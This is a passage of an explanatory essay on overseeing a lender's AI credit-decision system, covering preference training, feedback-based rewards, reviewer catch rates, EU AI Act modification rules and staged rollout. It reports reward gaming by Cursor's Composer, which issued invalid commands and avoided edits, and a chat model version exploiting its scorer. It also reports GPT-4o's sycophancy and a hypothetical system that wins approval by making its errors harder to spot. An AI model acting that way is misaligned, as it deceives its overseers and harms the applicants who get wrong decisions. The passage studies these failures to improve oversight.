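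Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the scoring model. It uses the same loss but replaces *r*(*x*, *y*) with β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)], where π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the letter, π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β controls how close the new model stays to the original. Training on the pair increases the probability of the corrected letter relative to the rejected one.

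Neither version of the loss depends on whether the preferred letter is accurate. If a hurried reviewer prefers a friendly letter that gives the wrong income limit, training reinforces the mistake along with the tone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) applied preference training to the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and the researchers trained scoring models on their choices. Other models predicted user behaviour, such as whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The data on user behaviour were noisy even after filtering, so the annotators' choices remained the main reward. The predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up only helped to select training examples.

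After the public launch in July 2024, the researchers compared eight new versions with the existing one, each for a week on randomly assigned users. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

The exception was version 12, which reduced use by 2.9% when real users tried it. It had looked like one of the best versions because, on conversations from real users, the scoring model scored its responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual range of 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited quirks of the scoring model, and they now treat a figure above 65% as a warning.

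They could detect the problem because they measured both what users did and what the scoring model predicted. But their final measure was engagement, and people may return to a character that flatters them whether or not it helps them.

### Rewards based on what users do

A system can also learn directly from users' behaviour, by reinforcement learning. It tries different actions, software gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor does this for its code suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

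0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mostly gained by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

The engineers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up for another editor, in which the software records a rejection if the user does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds. Someone who reads a long suggestion carefully and accepts it after twelve seconds is therefore recorded as having rejected it. A lender that rewarded quick approvals in this way would train its system to produce recommendations that people can approve without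 much reading.

Cursor has also applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

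Twice, however, Composer learned to earn rewards in ways the engineers hadn't intended. The training software discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

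Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent avoids it. That seems right for a refusal to edit, but it's less convincing for a hidden fault in code, which the user may accept and keep for months.

### When approval rewards the wrong system

Suppose the lender rewards its system each time a reviewer approves a recommendation. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, it wins approval with probability

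1 − *F* − *p*(*H* − *F*).

The system's extra reward for being right rather than wrong is therefore *H* − *F*. This is 0.55 for the reviewers assumed so far (*H* = 60%, *F* = 5%) but only 0.28 for tired reviewers with *H* = 30% and *F* = 2%. It is zero if reviewers approve everything.

A system can also raise its approval rate by making its errors harder to notice. The table compares two versions on the 2,000 marked files. The persuasive version makes more errors, but its confident explanations lower reviewers' rates to those of the tired reviewers.

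| Version | Wrong recommendations | *H* | *F* | Approved | Errors remaining after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 400 | 60% | 5% | 84% | 240 |
| Persuasive | 500 | 30% | 2% | 91% | 380 |

Training for approval would favour the persuasive version, although 140 more applicants would receive a wrong decision.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on the approvals of tired overseers could create a feedback loop. The system learns to produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so people examine its work even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked, correct work.

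Evidence supports parts of the argument. In some studies, people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In others, people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Researchers also found that in some conversations with Claude, users' beliefs or actions had drifted further from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

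They have not observed the whole loop. They call it "potential" and cite no case in which developers trained a system on tired people's approvals and then found that it had become harder to oversee. They suggest looking for it by checking whether a system's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers tire.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, showed that rewards based on user feedback can contribute to a similar problem. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In an account published that May, the company said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

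The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

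Kongsilp's experiments are the most direct test of what happens when a system keeps learning from people's reactions, although the people were simulated and the models were very small. In the main experiments, a model bought products in an online shop by day and trained at night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. Kongsilp scored the model out of 100 on tasks kept out of training.

When the judge used the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two weeks. In year-long runs where the model judged itself after hearing the user's reaction, the average score ended at 5.

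Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version classified polite disappointment ("thank you so much for trying") as approval. Three of its five runs trained on such failures on the first night and ended with scores of 3 or less. A stricter version learned only from clear verdicts on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true outcome, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. They had only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

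In the customer-service experiment, customers could not see the database the agent was supposed to update, so they sincerely thanked it for tasks it had not completed. Of the conversations accepted for training, 80% were failures. After this training, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4%. The rate also fell, to 13%, in runs trained on true outcomes, so false approval can explain only part of the decline.

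None of these cases involved tired professional reviewers, so that part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument remains untested. The other parts have support from outside their paper: Composer exploited gaps in its reward, and Kongsilp's models got worse after training on failures that users had thanked them for. Even without proof of the whole loop, the lender has enough reason not to use its reviewers' approvals as a reward.

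### Measuring success without the reviewers' approval

The lender should judge a change by measures that do not improve merely because reviewers like the system's output more. It can use the error rate in blind second reviews, the results of the random audit of unmarked files and the number of successful appeals. Repayment is also independent of the reviewers, but it takes months to observe. A specialist can complete an audit within days, so audits suit frequent changes better.

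An improvement may not show up when someone else measures it. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used their video checker to improve videos. If it judged a video physically implausible, software rewrote the prompt to address the problem and generated the video again. Of 65 videos that the checker had first judged implausible, it judged 49 plausible after the rewrite. But when an independent rating system scored all 589 videos in the test, the share that met its standard rose only from 22.8% to 23.1%. The rating system may have missed a real improvement, or the rewrites may have only satisfied the checker, and the results don't show which. A lender would have the same difficulty interpreting its results if the same reviewers supplied the corrections and judged the outcome.

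The value of feedback also depends on whether the person giving it can see what happened. The lender's reviewers have the applicant's documents and can check a recommendation against them. A refused applicant usually can't check the decision, so the lender shouldn't treat the absence of a complaint as a sign that it was right. It is safer not to draw lessons from an unclear reaction.

### Giving more weight to reviewers who catch errors

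The lender can use its tests with seeded errors to determine how much weight to give each reviewer's decision. If one alert reviewer overrides a marked recommendation and two tired colleagues independently approve it, a majority vote would label the recommendation correct.

As before, the odds that a marked recommendation is wrong start at 1 to 4, and the alert reviewer's override multiplies them by 12. Each tired colleague's approval divides them by (1 − *F*)/(1 − *H*) = 0.98/0.7, or 1.4. This gives final odds of about 1.5 to 1, so there is a 60% chance that the system was wrong despite both approvals. If the two colleagues had been as alert as the first reviewer, the chance would be only 35%.

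A probability of 60% is too uncertain for a training label, so the lender should send the file to a specialist. The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all misunderstood the same rule, the calculation would give a wrong label a high weight.

Each reviewer sees only about 12 seeded errors a month, too few to adjust the weight given to her approvals monthly. After a year she will have seen about 150, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. The lender could also pool the whole team's results by time of day to see whether approvals made late in a shift should be given less weight.

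*The Digital Apprentice* uses a simpler system of weights. A human correction counts as 1, and an automated comparison counts between 0.2 and 0.5. The weights reflect where a record came from, but not how well the person reviews. The paper notes that a low correction rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and it recommends regular tests with seeded errors to tell the difference. These tests are important because the proposal makes a low correction rate one of the conditions for giving the system more autonomy.

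### Keeping test cases out of training

A system that already has the answers to a test will do well on it whether or not the system has improved. In the factory experiment, scoring the detector on photographs that the engineer had corrected moved its results closer to perfect, because its memory now contained regions from those photographs. Abbas and colleagues therefore measured improvement only on photographs that had never been available for correction. Nie and colleagues also kept their test and training conversations separate.

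The lender should assign people, not files, to the test set, and do so at random before anyone reviews their applications. If someone applies for a loan in March and again in June, her two files will be almost the same, and removing exact copies won't catch them. The lender could reserve every tenth applicant and have colleagues decide a sample of those files blind. Engineers would have to keep the reserved cases out of everything that can influence the system, including the rules, the stored examples and the scoring model.

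Even a held-out test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions that are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. She should compare versions on a separate development set and use the test set only for the version she intends to release. The lender also needs to add new cases regularly, because a set collected before the minimum income changed would penalise a system that applies the current rule.

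## Releasing the changed system and adjusting the oversight

Suppose the lender bought its system from a software company, which has now built a version that reads employment contracts. The new version reduces wrong recommendations among the 2,000 marked files from 400 to 100. Before it decides any applications, someone has to establish whether the change needs a new legal assessment and whether the new version works on live cases. The lender then has to reconsider its reviews, because a reviewer who works as before would now create more errors than she catches.

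### What the Act requires of systems that change

The European Commission's *Article 15* (paragraph 4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must design such a system to prevent, as far as possible, biased outputs from distorting the data it later uses, and must counteract any feedback loop that remains. Training only on decisions that reviewers made without seeing the system's output would help.

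It is unclear whether the paragraph covers a system like the lender's. A system that adjusts itself after every decision plainly continues to learn, but one that engineers retrain every few months may not, because it stays fixed in between. Article 10 would still require the provider to examine the training data for biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Deman (2026) nevertheless argues in a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, that the Act leaves a gap for emergent bias, which arises while a system is in use.

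Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by actively collecting, documenting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. One purpose, according to Recital 155 in the AI Act Explorer, is to let providers use experience of their systems in use to improve them. The lender's confirmed overrides and blind audits would serve that purpose well. But Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide such data, so a provider could monitor its system without seeing a review record.

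The Commission originally had until February 2026 to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin. Although Article 72 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in that chapter. In practice, Article 72 therefore seems to start applying when that chapter does.

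### When a change needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It requires a new assessment, even if only the current customer uses the system. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

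A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. It might describe quarterly retraining on the same kind of data and set limits on the error rate overall and in each group of applicants. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification. Article 43(4) states this expressly for systems that continue to learn, and the reference to planned changes in the definition of substantial modification supports the same result for other systems. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the planned changes, so the lender can check them before buying the system.

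In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) tests the definition on a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, or adding a feature that analyses videos, would probably be a substantial change if the original assessment did not cover it. It is harder to classify retraining on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying model with a newer one. Each could change the results for some group of applicants even though the system still does the same job.

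The same uncertainty affects the lender's changes.

| Change | Is it likely to be substantial? |
|---|---|
| Enter the new minimum income | Probably not, if the provider supplied a setting for it |
| Read employment contracts | Possibly, because a new kind of input can cause new kinds of error |
| Retrain on corrected cases | It depends on the planned limits and on the results for each group |
| Stop reviewing marked files | Possibly, because this changes the oversight |

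The last row is based on Schnurr's list of changes that could affect compliance, which includes changes to human oversight arrangements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series that published the paper, and companies like these would benefit if providers could plan changes broadly. But the difficult cases arise from the wording of the Act, and the Commission has not yet settled them. IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, lists guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

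The Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not change the definition or Article 43(4). A system in use before December 2027 still stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so a lender might leave known errors uncorrected to avoid the Act. The text also leaves open whether retraining alone counts as a change of design.

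### When the lender becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. If the lender retrains the system on its own corrections, it remains a deployer as long as the software company included such retraining in its assessment and the lender stays within the limits assessed. If the company never assessed the retraining and the results affect compliance, for instance by making the system less accurate for self-employed applicants, the lender takes on the provider's duties. These include the technical documentation, the conformity assessment and monitoring under Article 72.

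The company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help. Under the Omnibus, this includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so the two sides could easily disagree about how much the company must reveal. The lender would do well to settle this in the contract before any retraining.

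### Changes approved in advance in the United States

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it can also approve the manufacturer's plan for future changes to the device. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose whether to submit a plan.

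A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

The FDA reads the plan before the device reaches patients, whereas a company selling a credit-scoring system in the EU assesses its own. An authority might not look at that plan until something has gone wrong. The lender could still ask the company for a plan in the American format. For employment contracts, the plan might list the clauses the system will learn to read, require a test on 100 files from each affected group, and rule out a release if the error rate rises in any group.

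### One correction on its way to the provider

In March, a reviewer overrode the refusal of application 0417 because the applicant's contract guaranteed a thirteenth salary. A colleague confirmed the override, and an analyst found 70 cases in which the system had lacked the applicant's contract. The lender reports the fault to the software company. The company reproduces it, adds contracts to the system's inputs, checks the change against its plan, tests it and updates the instructions. The lender's reviewers can see whether the new version handles such applications correctly only after these steps are complete. Several obstacles can delay the correction before it reaches them.

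The contract between the two companies may not cover review records. The Act requires a written agreement between a provider and the suppliers of its components, but not one between a provider and a deployer about corrections. The lender may also hesitate to improve a product that its competitors use. The contract should therefore specify which records the lender will share, who may benefit from them, and how quickly the provider must respond to a confirmed fault.

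The file contains personal data that the lender collected to decide on a loan. Training a product that the software company sells to other banks is a different purpose, and the GDPR restricts such reuse. Removing the applicant's name may not be enough, because her employer, salary and dates could still identify her. The company can make this correction without her file if it knows that some contracts guarantee a thirteenth salary and that the system never received them. It can test the repair on invented contracts. Retraining on real cases is harder to arrange, and the company may have to do it inside the lender's systems.

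The Omnibus sets stricter limits on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. A new Article 4a lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they may not give anyone else access and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The lender could therefore tell the company that the system wrongly refuses applicants from one ethnic group more often, but it could not send the records that show this.

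Trade secrets cause difficulties for both the company and the lender. The company can't tell an error from a policy without knowing the lender's credit rules, and the lender can't tell whether a fact was missing without knowing what the system receives. They could exchange test cases that state the facts and the right answer but leave out the full rulebook and the model's design.

Finally, the review record identifies the reviewer as R5 and shows that she took 16 minutes. The company needs to know that a colleague confirmed her decision, but not who she is or how fast she works, so the lender should remove her code and review time. In Germany, works councils have a say in the use of technical systems that can monitor employees. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour. An AI tool that gave tired reviewers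 fewer files might therefore need human oversight of its own.

### Running the new version beside the old one

The lender first tests the changed system on 200 marked applications that nobody has used to build or correct either version. It finds 10 wrong recommendations, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. This is clearly better than the old 20%. But if only 20 of the applications came from self-employed people and one of those 20 recommendations was wrong, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 24%. The lender needs more applications from small groups before it can judge how the change affects them.

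It also has to test unmarked files. A version that had only become overconfident would stop marking many of its errors, so the marked files would look better while the unmarked ones got worse. In this example, the unmarked files still contain 200 errors, so the new total is 300.

For the next month, both versions process every application, but the lender uses only the old version's recommendations. Since each recommendation is either approval or refusal, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 500 applications and the new version is right on 400 of them. The lender doesn't know this, so it picks 100 of the disagreements at random and has colleagues decide them without seeing either recommendation. If the colleagues agree with the new version 80 times, it is probably right in between 71% and 87% of all the disagreements, and the improvement is unlikely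 to be luck.

The other 20 cases show who would be worse off. If 12 of them came from self-employed applicants, the lender should find out why before going further. The comparison cannot reveal the 200 errors that both versions make, so the random audit of unmarked files has to continue.

After that, the new version can decide a small share of applications. Software should choose these at random. The old version keeps running, and whenever the two versions disagree on an application, the lender holds back the letter until an employee has decided the case.

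| Share decided by the new version | Applications a month | Disagreements an employee decides |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 125 |
| 100% | 10,000 | A sample of 100 from about 500 |

Before this stage, the lender must decide whether the changed system needs a new assessment. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, for which Article 60 sets separate rules. Schnurr notes that it is uncertain how the exemption applies to companies that send some users to a new version to compare results. Releasing the new version to 5% of applicants affects the decisions made about them, unlike a silent comparison.

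The lender should also write down beforehand what will make it return to the old version. Reasons might include an unexpected jump in refusals, contracts that fail to reach the system, or a group for which the versions disagree in at least 20 cases and the old one is right in at least half of them. The supervisor should be able to switch back alone. The lender must keep the old version ready and updated with the current minimum income, or switching back would bring back an error it had already fixed.

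Switching back protects only later applicants. The lender also has to re-examine the applications that the faulty version refused. If that version refused 30% of the applications it handled, that means re-examining about 150 after a month of using it for 5% of applications, but 3,000 after a month of full use.

### Fewer errors that are harder to find

An update can make another part of a process worse even if nobody changes that part. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because the hospital's supplier validated them on the old estimates. Similarly, the lender measured its reviewers' catch rate on the old version's errors, and they may catch a smaller share of the new version's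 errors.

Suppose that 300 of the old version's 400 errors were easy to check against a document, and reviewers caught 70% of them. The other 100 required a difficult judgement, and reviewers caught 30%. Combining the two groups gives the 60% catch rate. If the new version eliminates the 300 easy errors, the catch rate falls to 30%, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In a laboratory search experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching images differs from reading loan files, so the lender cannot use these figures to predict how many errors its reviewers will miss, but they are a reason to measure that number again.

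The table shows how review affects the new version's 2,000 marked files, with a false override rate of 5% in every row. In the rows with a colleague's check, a colleague reads each override and a third person settles disagreements.

| Review | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 60% | 60 | 95 | 135 |
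| One reviewer | 30% | 30 | 95 | 165 |
| With a colleague's check | 60% | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| With a colleague's check | 30% | 15 | 9 | 94 |

Even if the catch rate stays at 60%, a single reviewer now corrects 60 errors but creates 95 by wrongly overriding 5% of the 1,900 correct recommendations, a net increase of 35. At 10 euros a review, the lender would be paying 20,000 euros a month to make its decisions worse. Better detection alone would not justify that cost. A reviewer who caught all 100 errors would still create 95, and the net reduction of 5 would be worth only 2,500 euros.

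The decision is closer because the lender already has colleagues check overrides. At a catch rate of 60%, this procedure costs about 22,700 euros and prevents 41 errors, worth about 20,600 euros. It would pay for itself if an error cost more than about 550 euros instead of 500. At a catch rate of 30%, it prevents only 6 errors and costs far more than it saves. The lender therefore needs a new test, using seeded errors of the kinds the new version makes, before it decides how much to review.

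### Reducing review and restoring it

If the new test shows a low catch rate, the lender should first try to raise it, perhaps by giving reviewers better documents or practice with the new errors. If that fails, the lender can reduce review once blind samples have shown a low error rate for at least two months, overall and in each group large enough to test. The audit of unmarked files must also show that errors have not moved to those files.

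A manager who sees only a drop in overrides can't tell whether the system improved or the reviewers were tired. Alert reviewers would override 155 of the new version's marked recommendations, compared with 320 of the old version's. But tired reviewers, with a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 2%, would have overridden 152 of the old version's recommendations.

The lender can start by stopping routine review for a random half of the marked files and comparing the results with the other half. It must first check whether the provider's instructions, which Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to follow, call for an employee to read every marked file. The recommendations that are no longer reviewed may need one of the GDPR's exceptions, as the unmarked ones may, and they still need a supervisor.

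If the lender ends routine review, it should still have two colleagues decide 200 marked files a month blind. At an error rate of 5%, they would find about 10 errors a month. The lender could restore full review whenever they find 18 or more in a month. That would happen by chance about once in seven years if the error rate stayed at 5%, but in about 85% of months if it had risen to 11%.

The lender should restore review without waiting for the sample after events such as a new version of the system, a change in the credit rules, a new kind of applicant, or a cluster of successful appeals with the same cause. If the problem affects only one group, the lender can restore review for that group alone. A single person should be able to order more review, but reducing it should require the agreement of someone who does not gain from the savings.

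The lender can restore review only if it still has people to do it. Reading 2,000 marked files a month at 17 minutes each takes about 567 hours. If the lender had kept only three of its eight reviewers, they would have 360 hours a month, and more than 700 applicants would be waiting after the first month. The lender could instead give the other five reviewers different work and have them decide some applications unaided each month to stay ready to return to reviewing.
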